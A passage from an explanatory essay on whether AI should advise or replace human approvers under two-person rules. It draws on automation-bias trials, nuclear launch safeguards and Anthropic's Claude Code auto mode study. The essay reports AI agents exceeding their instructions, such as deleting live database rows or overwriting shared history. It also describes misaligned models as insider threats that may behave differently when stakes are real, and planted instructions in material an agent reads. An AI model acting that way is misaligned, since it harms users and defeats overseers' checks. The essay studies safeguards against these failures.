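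He and colleagues also simulated committees, in which two novices gave a diagnosis and a third broke any tie. They compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if its members' errors had been unrelated. The shortfall was 0.06 without AI and 0.02 with AI during practice. But AI help during training alone raised it to 0.07, even though individual accuracy improved. In a second experiment, novices used the AI for 15 scans and then judged 15 more without it. On the later scans, their committees' shortfall was 0.03, half that of committees of novices who had never used the AI.

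A likely explanation is that beginners make similar mistakes, and an AI that is usually right removes many of them, leaving errors that are more varied. However, when the AI was wrong, about a third of the novices who could see its opinion followed it. The average over all the scans can improve even if errors cluster on the scans that the AI misreads. Each novice also worked alone, and a computer combined their answers to simulate a committee.

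This only partly answers the objection. Shared advice can make two people's errors less alike overall if they would otherwise make many of the same ones, as two inexperienced clerks might. Two specialists with different training have fewer errors in common to begin with, so the AI's mistakes could make up most of the errors they share. The advice also does the most harm when an attacker chooses the cases, because the attacker will look for a payment that the AI misreads.

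### Trials with pharmacists

Before a prescription leaves a pharmacy, a pharmacist checks that the pills in the bottle match the drug prescribed. Researchers at the University of Michigan built an AI system that identifies pills from a photograph, and tested its advice on licensed pharmacists in simulated checks. In every trial the pharmacists checked alone, so the results don't show what a second pharmacist would have caught.

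*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial, in which 30 pharmacists each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI help. In each set, 24 bottles contained the wrong drug. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the AI judged that the pill matched the prescription in imprint, color, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). The other half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Decisions made without AI can't be divided according to its advice, so the same figure appears twice for each kind of bottle.

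| Bottle contains | AI's advice | No AI | AI, certainty hidden | AI, certainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | Reject (correct) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug | Accept (incorrect) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug | Accept (correct) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug | Reject (incorrect) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Pharmacists working without AI accepted nearly one in five of the wrong drugs, while those who received a correct warning and saw how certain the AI was accepted about one in 25. False warnings did harm, but in a pharmacy the usual harm is an unnecessary second look.

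The most dangerous case is a wrong drug that the AI approves, and the trial provides much weaker evidence about it than the percentages suggest. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions, and the gap between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions versus 23. A difference of two decisions is too small to establish Lester and colleagues' conclusion that showing uncertainty acted as a safeguard against bad advice. The chart did seem to make pharmacists more cautious in general, since they were more likely to reject a bottle whether or not it contained the right drug. Over all 100 bottles, pharmacists were correct 91.3% of the time without AI, 94.2% with the simpler display and 93.1% with the chart.

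The AI model is more than 98% accurate, but the researchers deliberately included many of its mistakes, so in the trial it misidentified about one pill in five. A working pharmacist would see far fewer errors and might be less prepared for them. The checks without AI also used different photographs, which makes the comparison with no AI less certain than the comparison between the two displays.

Showing uncertainty affected trust as well as decisions. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) found that pharmacists who saw the uncertainty chart trusted the AI more by the end of the study. They also lost more trust when it approved a wrong drug, which is how an approver should react. With either display, one error reduced trust in the AI more than one success increased it.

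*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) later tested the timing of advice by having 50 pharmacists use two versions of the system. One showed its advice from the start, and the other showed it only after the pharmacist had decided, and only if it differed from the decision. The paper reports trust and not accuracy, and overall the timing made little difference to trust. The exception was when the system wrongly flagged a correctly filled bottle. Trust then fell by about 18 points out of 100 if the alarm came after the pharmacist had correctly accepted the bottle, and by about 16 if the wrong advice had been visible from the start. A company that shows advice second should expect staff to resent false alarms more, and perhaps to start dismissing the true ones.

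The same paper reports that in 93% of the AI's mistakes, it confused the pill with another of the same color and shape. People presumably confuse those pills too. If so, two pharmacists and an AI could all miss the same wrong drug without any of them influencing the others.

### When the system stays silent

The version that appeared only when it disagreed gives no warning if the pharmacist and the AI make the same mistake. *When Silence Signals Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón, 2026) is an editorial about software that screens prescriptions and interrupts the pharmacist only when something looks risky. It warns that, because most prescriptions pass without an alert and most of those are fine, staff come to treat the lack of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is correct. They may then stop considering the patient's other illnesses or the purpose of the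 treatment, which the software may not have checked either.

A model that learned from last year's prescriptions may become less accurate as drugs, patients and prescribing habits change. Pharmacists get no sign that its alerts have become less reliable, because a missed risk looks the same on the screen as a safe prescription. Responsibility is often unclear as well, since the vendor and the IT department may control the software while the staff who answer for medication safety have no authority over it.

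The editorial has no data of its own, but another of Skitka's experiments tested something close to its central claim. Eighty students worked through 100 events in the flight simulation, half of the students with the automated aid and half without. The aid announced 94 of the events. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although both groups had identical instruments. The students with the aid had evidently stopped watching for anything it didn't announce.

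People with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. A manager who looked only at the total would keep the aid, which would be sensible for routine work. But the total can be misleading under a two-person rule, because the rule exists to prevent rare, serious mistakes, and those may be the ones that produce no alert.

A second approver can make the problem worse. If the first sees no warning and approves the payment, the second sees no warning and a colleague's approval, and has even less reason to open the invoice. It might help if the adviser listed what it has and hasn't compared, for example "account number matches supplier record; amount not checked against invoice". None of the experiments described here tested such a list, and the failure of Skitka's "Verify" prompt suggests that people would soon stop reading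 it if it looked much the same every time.

### Keeping the two checks separate

The most common proposal is that approvers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In the payment example, each approver would open the invoice and type the amount and account number before the software showed its own reading. The log would contain both, so an auditor could see who changed their mind and in which direction.

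Researchers have tested this order on individuals, with conflicting results. Kim and colleagues (2026) describe two of these experiments. In one, by Yin and colleagues, physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came after their own first opinion. In the other, by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists did worse that way because they rarely revised what they had already decided. Lester and colleagues mention a third option, tested by Gajos and Mamykina, in which the AI explains the relevant facts but gives no recommendation. Every arrangement Gajos and Mamykina tried improved people's decisions, but only this one also helped them learn. This option suits a two-person rule well because it gives approvers something to check without telling them the answer.

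Reluctance to revise a first opinion is less of a drawback when the advice is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects including skin cancer and fake videos. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, but they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong.

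A second proposal is to give AI advice only to the first approver and have the second work from the original documents. A mistake in the AI's summary could then mislead only one of them directly. No trial seems to have tested this under a real two-person rule, but Berger and colleagues simulated a related arrangement. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person decided, also without AI advice. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person AI advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

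The arrangement gives the AI a vote, because a case ends as soon as the AI and the first person agree. It also did almost 12 points worse than ordinary advice in the cases where the AI was wrong. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the unadvised second person chose a different answer from the AI's only 47% of the time. The rest of the time, they made the same mistake without having seen the AI's answer, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. Withholding advice from the second approver prevents the AI from influencing them, but it doesn't prevent mistakes caused by a misleading document.

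Withholding AI advice from one approver also means that person misses its correct warnings. In the pharmacists' trial, people without AI accepted 18.8% of the wrong drugs. The separation is also easy to undo. If the first approver mentions what the AI found, the remark primes the second approver, who may find it more persuasive from a colleague than on a screen. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, participants gave human advice more weight than AI advice presented as equally valid. The software would therefore have to hide both the AI's advice and the first approver's comments until the second approver had recorded a decision.

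The third proposal is to show the original record beside the AI's output. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eye movements of 30 pharmacists during the pill-checking task. When AI help was available, 19% to 26% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) were on it. The pharmacists still looked at the photograph of the filled bottle as often as before, and they spent longer on the original images when the advice was wrong.

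That is encouraging, but Skitka's students also had the original record, with the gauges and the map on the same screen as the aid, and they knew both were always accurate. In the experiment with solo participants, they still followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. The most likely reason for the difference is workload. The pharmacists only had to compare two pictures, while the students had to keep a moving target in the circle as they checked the gauges and the map. An approver who handles payments between meetings probably has a workload more like the students'.

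Experiments on pairs support only two remedies, training about automation bias and individual feedback, and neither involves the display. The training reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment whether people worked alone or together. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, similarly found in three experiments with individuals that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI on medical decisions. Individual feedback restored the advantage of a second person in Cymek's 2018 experiments.

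Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. A company that uses seeded errors could instead score each approver separately. If it records only whether the pair caught the error, an approver who never opens the invoice gets the same score as the colleague who does.

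## The case for keeping AI out, and the nuclear example

Even with these remedies, some bad approvals will get through. A company can tolerate that if it can reverse a payment or restore a deleted database from a backup, but nobody can call back a missile after launch. The case for keeping AI out of a two-person rule is strongest for irreversible acts like this, and for organizations that fear insiders may work against them. In those cases, both approvals should come from vetted people whose judgment has not been influenced by a shared AI system.

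One reason to keep AI out of two-person decisions is that sharing a model makes an attacker's job easier. To get a harmful act past two people who work separately, an attacker has to recruit, threaten or deceive both. If they rely on the same AI model, an attacker who can control its output may deceive both at once. Unlike a bribe, which corrupts only the officer who takes it, the same deception may also work elsewhere because copies of a model share its weaknesses.

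A shared AI also gives influence to people outside the room, because whoever trains the model, maintains its servers or supplies its data may be able to change what both approvers see. All of them would need vetting too. The model itself is even harder to vet. Investigators can interview an officer's former colleagues, and supervisors can notice when someone becomes erratic or runs up debts. Developers can test a model, but it may behave differently when the stakes are real. The SL5 draft already counts misaligned models among insider threats.

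Unaided people miss errors that a machine would have caught, as the trial with pharmacists showed, so keeping AI out is a poor policy for invoices. It is more reasonable for a few grave acts, since an organization can select and train people specially for them. Lawmakers sometimes require two humans for more ordinary acts, as the European Union does for certain biometric matches, but the best-documented model is American nuclear practice.

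### The two-person concept for nuclear weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. The US Air Force calls its version the two-person concept. According to *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), its purpose is to reduce and detect opportunities for a person acting alone to do something incorrect or unauthorized to a weapon.

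The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is meant to limit opportunities to do harm. Units mark an area as a no-lone zone if someone could do harm there. If a person was alone in one and could have tampered with a weapon, anyone who finds out must report it, even if there is no sign of tampering. But two people may briefly lose sight of each other if neither could have done any damage in that time.

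A second person removes the opportunity for sabotage only if they would recognize it. Each team member must therefore know the task's safety and security requirements, have completed training, and be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure. They must also have been assigned to that task, so a trustworthy officer who happens to be nearby doesn't qualify. A member who sees something wrong must step in immediately, not just report it afterwards.

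Two people who both have only interim certification also cannot form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance cannot serve as the second person for someone inside. An unqualified visitor may enter to do a specific job, but only with two qualified escorts who can tell whether the visitor is doing it properly. Treating an AI as an escorted visitor would be hard, because few escorts could tell from a model's output that someone had tampered with the model.

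Everyone who handles nuclear weapons or controls access to them also has to pass continuing screening under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), the Pentagon's manual requires them to be dependable, mentally alert, technically proficient and able to adapt to emergencies. They also need emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. Engineers can measure a model's proficiency, but it is much less clear what would count as evidence of its allegiance.

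### How launch crews and coded locks divide authority

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a launch from Delta One, a Cold War control center for Minuteman missiles. A coded order arrived over the speakers, and the two officers on duty checked that it was authentic. They opened a small red safe, took out two keys, and each put one into their own console. The commander read out the codes from the countdown while the deputy verified and repeated them. Both then turned their keys at the same moment. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both at once.

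Even then, the two officers had cast only one vote. The launch also needed a vote from another control center or an airborne command post.

Most of this division of authority survives in the US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023). Two certified officers must be on duty, and both must authenticate an order before carrying it out. At least two control centers must normally be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one center sends a launch command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the others a chance to notice and stop it. The rules presumably let one center launch alone because an attack could disable the others. Two officers who conspired to launch would succeed only if every other crew failed to stop them before the timer ran out.

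Conspirators would also need codes. The Department of Defense describes permissive action links, which are coded locks built into warheads, and a separate system that requires codes before an intercontinental missile can launch. No individual, courier team or installation team may have a combination of codes and devices that would reveal everything needed to launch. An AI that helped everyone who handles codes could end up with that combination.

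The rules also guard against people who know how to defeat the system, whatever their rank. One officer may sleep during a shift, but both must be awake if the authentication materials are unlocked or anyone else is in the room. Senior commanders of the unit are exempt when they visit alone, but only if they have never had access to studies of unauthorized launches and don't know the current unlock codes.

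Keeping AI out doesn't require keeping all machines out. American nuclear practice depends on locks, timers, seals and alarms, which enforce rules without recommending anything. The Defense Department says in its manual that such measures provide no "absolute assurance" against an accident or unauthorized act, and it calls for layers of them so that a single failure is less likely to cause either.

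### The president needs nobody's consent

These rules govern the handling of weapons and the execution of orders, but the president alone decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that a president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule the order. The codes on the card that a president carries only prove who is giving the order.

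Advisers take part in a nuclear launch decision if there is time. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command for a launch. He would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications. Military personnel must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

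The usual defense of the president's sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Detecting the attack and sending the order would use up some of that time, and some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. That defense doesn't apply to a first strike that the president has days to consider. Bills introduced in the current Congress would restrict first use or require notice to Congress. In a poll cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

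The nuclear example is a weaker precedent for two-person decisions than it appears, because the two launch officers verify that an order is genuine but aren't asked to judge whether it is wise. American launch procedure is therefore not a model for a company that wants two people to judge whether a payment is right.

### Minot, 2007

On August 29, 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared a B-52 to carry 12 cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles hung from two pylons, six on each. All were supposed to be inert, but the six on one pylon had nuclear warheads.

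According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four different groups should have checked the payload before takeoff:

- The crew in the storage area did not examine all the missiles before releasing them.
- The crew that towed the pylons away did not verify what they carried.
- The ground crew at the aircraft accepted the missiles without a proper check.
- An officer on the flight crew, who had the last chance to see the error, inspected only the pylon with the inert missiles.

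The aircraft stood at Minot overnight and flew to Barksdale the next day. The warheads sat on the ramp there for another nine hours, until a crew that came to unload the aircraft followed the procedure correctly and found them.

If each of the four groups had independently skipped its check one time in 100, all four would have failed together once in 100 million movements. The failures much more likely had common causes. Each crew had reason to assume that the one before it had checked, and the whole base may have become careless about the same task. The Defense Science Board (2007) looked for systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* describes the flight as a symptom of declining attention to the nuclear mission while the military concentrated on the Middle East.

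The mistake also disabled the other protections. A two-person rule works only if someone first recognizes that it applies, and nobody applies it to missiles they believe are inert. For more than a day, one person could therefore have been alone with six nuclear warheads without anyone considering it a violation.

The Minot incident counts against the view that vetted people are enough. No machine had biased the crews, and there is no suggestion of malice. A gate that released a pylon only after someone had scanned every missile on it would probably have stopped the flight. But such a gate needs only a list of serial numbers and a lock, so the incident supports enforcing checks rather than adding AI advice.

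### Malmstrom, 2014

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, one of three Minuteman missile bases, had cheated on proficiency tests, which embarrassed the screening program. *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force* puts the number involved at 92. The investigation substantiated misconduct by 79 officers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

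Harper (2014) reports in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* that investigators discovered the cheating while looking into suspected drug use, when they found test material on officers' phones. The inquiry eventually implicated about half of the base's launch officers. PBS reports that four officers known as "librarians" were at the core of the cheating ring.

The official report blamed the base's leaders as well as those who cheated. Commanders had demanded perfect scores while tacitly condoning some of the ways people got them, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the colonel in charge resigned. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, the most junior officers. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*,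 thought they had probably adopted standards already in place when they arrived.

A two-person team needs members who can detect an incorrect act. Proficiency tests are one way to find out whether they can, but after the cheating, a perfect score was little evidence of competence. None of this shows that a crew would have launched a missile without an order, and the codes and the other control centers would still have been obstacles to an unauthorized launch.

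The case also weakens the assumption that two screened people will act independently. These officers had all passed the screening, yet for years they helped each other break the rules or at least kept quiet about it. They faced the same pressure for perfect scores and learned the same habits from their seniors. A shared workplace can influence two people as thoroughly as a shared machine does, and an organization that keeps AI out still has to guard against that influence.

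### Sagan's warning about redundancy

Political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding another check, the natural response to failures like these, can backfire. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials and experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might make the facilities less secure.

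The first reason is common-mode error, in which a single failure defeats several safeguards together. Every new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 is a traitor, and any traitor can let attackers in, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of having at least one traitor, while a site with 50 has almost a 5% chance. The second reason is social shirking, his term for social loafing. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take greater risks. For example, a company might let its AI agents touch more valuable systems because two people now approve each action.

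In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested these ideas by adding guards to a computer simulation of a simple security system. Common-mode error could make the system less secure, and overcompensation made that effect worse. Shirking wasted the extra guards but did not, on its own, make the site less secure than before.

Shirking rarely makes two checkers worse than one, because each would have to become much less careful. Suppose one checker catches 90% of errors. Two who work just as hard, and whose misses are unrelated, catch 99%. The pair would do worse than the single checker only if each one's rate fell below about 68%. In the experiments on pairs who monitored automation, two people did about as well as one.

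Common-mode error is the more serious objection, but it applies differently to a two-person rule. A second key holder can't do harm alone, as Sagan's extra guard can, because the act needs both keys. If one officer in 1,000 is disloyal and the two officers' loyalties are unrelated, both will be disloyal in one pair in a million. That figure is too optimistic, since one traitor may recruit the other, but requiring a second approval still takes power from the first person without giving the second the power to act alone. The second person does add a danger if the role gives them new access, such as entry to the storage area, that they could use without their partner.

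The practical question is then how many people a task needs, and Bunn (2004) framed a reply to Sagan that way in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Air Force safety rules also limit the number of people in any nuclear operation to the minimum the work requires. Sagan's argument is a reason to be cautious about an AI adviser too. The adviser is an additional component that could fail, that approvers could rely on, and that could lead managers to attempt something riskier. Unlike a second human key holder, it can also influence both people who must approve the act.

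### Current policy on AI and nuclear weapons

Governments have mostly agreed that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have said much less about what AI may do beforehand.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes this as an agreement that AI systems should not have the authority to launch. The agreement was a political commitment, and neither country could check what the other had built.

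The following month, Congress included a similar principle in section 1638 of the annual defense act. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the statement, under which AI should not compromise the safeguards on weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. A launch that went ahead automatically unless someone stopped it would be hard to reconcile with this. But the statement doesn't call for two humans, or for humans who have received no advice from AI. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications.

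Earlier guidance from the Biden administration went further. In a nonbinding text from February 2023, quoted by Fox News, the administration asked countries to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Section 1638 has no equivalent to "informing", which would cover much of early warning.

Bills introduced in 2026 repeat the division. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and says the decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief". It therefore protects one person's authority rather than a two-person rule. The *SAM AI Bill* (2026), a draft from Senator Gillibrand's office, would apply earlier in the process, classing any Pentagon use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as high-consequence.

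Some arms control groups think the principle of human control has become too vague to be useful. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that countries are already integrating AI without adequate safeguards. It calls on all nuclear powers to review their systems. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) urged agreements that would turn the principle into operational safeguards.

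### When AI shapes the warning

AI is entering nuclear operations through the warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes Pentagon plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was working on machine learning that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. AI could also help by recognizing faulty sensors, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

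These are good reasons to use AI, and a blanket ban could leave people with worse warnings. But detecting a launch is easier than interpreting it, and Agahi points out that a system may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. War planning raises a similar problem, because an AI that prepares the options influences the choice even if a human makes it.

Excluding AI from the launch center would not prevent a launch based on a false warning. If an AI mistook a test rocket for an attack and the president ordered retaliation, both launch officers would receive a genuine order, authenticate it correctly and turn their keys. The two-person rule would have worked as designed, but the AI would already have influenced the president's decision, the only step that requires just one person.

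The usual example of human judgment in such a case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computerized warning of American missiles was false and didn't report it as an attack. He doubted the warning because it showed only a handful of missiles, which made little sense as a first strike, and because ground radar had not confirmed them. An officer who saw only a single assessment combining every source would have had less reason to doubt it.

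American warning crews similarly look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm in a certain period. If the errors are unrelated, both will do so one time in a million. Now let one AI interpret both, and let *c* be the chance that it invents an attack in both at once. If *a* and *b* are the chances of the separate false alarms, the combined chance is

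*c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*.

If *c* is only 1 in 10,000, a doubly confirmed false alarm becomes about 100 times more likely. Even if the AI halved each sensor's own error rate, the total risk would barely change, because nearly all of it comes from the shared interpretation.

A military that uses AI in its warning systems can't realistically keep AI out of the decision entirely, but it can keep part of the evidence separate. One team could interpret the radar without AI while another used AI on the satellite data, and neither would see the other's conclusion until it had recorded its own. The team without AI would probably be slower and would raise some false alarms that software could have prevented. In exchange, both agreement and disagreement between the teams would be informative.

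The separation has to happen before the warning reaches the president, who could not examine raw radar data in under ten minutes. Officials would also have to resist saving time by combining the two assessments into one confident summary. The experiments on automation bias in pairs give little reason to expect a second adviser reading that same summary to catch what the first missed.

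## The case for counting AI as the second approver

A nuclear force can select and train people for a few grave acts, but an AI agent at a software company may ask an engineer to approve dozens or hundreds of small acts in a day, almost all of them harmless. After fifty harmless requests, the engineer may well approve the next one without reading it. An AI that checks the same requests doesn't tire, and it is cheap enough to run on every command. If it also stops more dangerous commands than the engineer does, requiring a second human could protect the company less than accepting the AI as the second approver.

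Until recently, the case for counting AI as the second approver was mostly guesswork. There is now evidence from coding agents and breast screening, and in both the AI did at least as well as the people it was compared with.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a particular action.

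A plan describes a whole piece of work, and the user reviewing it is already thinking about what should happen, whereas a permission request usually interrupts something else. The 39% suggests that people will read and refuse when they are asked few enough questions. It doesn't measure how much danger they catch, since they may turn down a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

When people get too many approval requests, they stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Many Claude Code users had turned off some or all of these requests. By June 2026, about half of those who ran it from the command line had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

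In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check called auto mode the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without being checked. For riskier actions, such as most commands that run programs or contact other systems, a model makes a quick decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the decisions go back to the user.

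The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations because a persuasive one could lead the checker to approve, the same risk as in a primed check between two people. It withholds the other material because an attacker may have planted instructions there. This partly answers AWS's objection to letting a model make the final decision. In the earlier example, the support ticket that calls orders-2019 a test database would not reach the checker.

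But the checker also has less information. If the user never mentioned orders-2019, the checker can't determine whether the agent found that name in a reliable record or made it up. A human approver could open the database and look. Anthropic has since given the checker a few facts of its own, such as whether a code repository is public.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

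Humans stopped 143 of the commands and auto mode stopped 937. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | AI blocked | AI allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Human approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Under a rule that required both approvals, either the human or the AI could stop a command, and together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the human alone would have stopped and six more than the AI alone.

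A second human would have helped much less than the AI did. If two testers each stopped 13.6% of the commands and their misses were independent, together they would stop about 25%. It would take 16 such testers to stop more than the AI did alone.

Six is also fewer than expected. If human and AI misses were unrelated, the testers would have stopped 13.6%, or about 16, of the 116 commands the AI allowed. The commands that got past the AI were evidently harder for people to catch too. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few that looked harmless to everyone could explain the gap.

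Fatigue explains part of the human result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI's rate stayed the same. Shorter sessions would help only a little, because most testers weren't reading the requests closely even at the start.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, rating how much harm each one contained and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so people who approve by hand may simply do riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions.

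### How far the Claude Code results go

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if its agents can work with fewer interruptions. It reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). This incentive alone is no reason to dismiss a gap as large as 143 to 937, but other features of the study matter more.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something and no intentions of their own to compare the command with. Their lack of intentions could be important because auto mode seems weakest at judging what the user wanted. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated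 the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project. The person who typed those words knows whether they meant that, so a real user could catch more of the AI's misses than the testers did.

The post about the study also doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands. That rate matters because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. In the earlier evaluation, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. That rate is acceptable, but it comes from an earlier version.

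Simon Willison, an independent developer, notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a paper by outside testers, reports that deliberately ambiguous requests led to more misses than Anthropic had reported.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and some of its customers do. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviews Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who turns auto mode off and verifies each action when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads every code review that Claude writes for other teams before it goes out. These exceptions are sensible because they keep a person's attention for acts that are hard to undo or that affect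 someone else.

More basically, auto mode as sold is not a second approver because it checks whether the user authorized the action. That protects an engineer from an overeager agent, but a dishonest engineer can still harm the company by asking for the deletion. Auto mode blocks some acts, such as sending secrets outside the company, even when the user requests them, but the user can switch to another mode or run the command by hand.

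For the AI's approval to count, a company would have to put the checker behind a gate that the engineer can't change and have it judge whether the company should allow the act at all, no matter who asks. Anthropic's study didn't test this arrangement. It shows that an AI can catch mistakes much better than an inattentive person, but catching mistakes is only half the purpose of a two-person rule.

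### AI in place of the second mammogram reader

Breast screening comes closer to a real substitution of AI for the second human approver. In several European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either finds an image suspicious, it can go to further discussion, so giving a woman the all-clear is much like a decision that needs two approvals.

The most direct test is a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms. The radiologists made their first readings without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The pair with the AI was statistically no worse at finding cancer and may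 have been slightly better.

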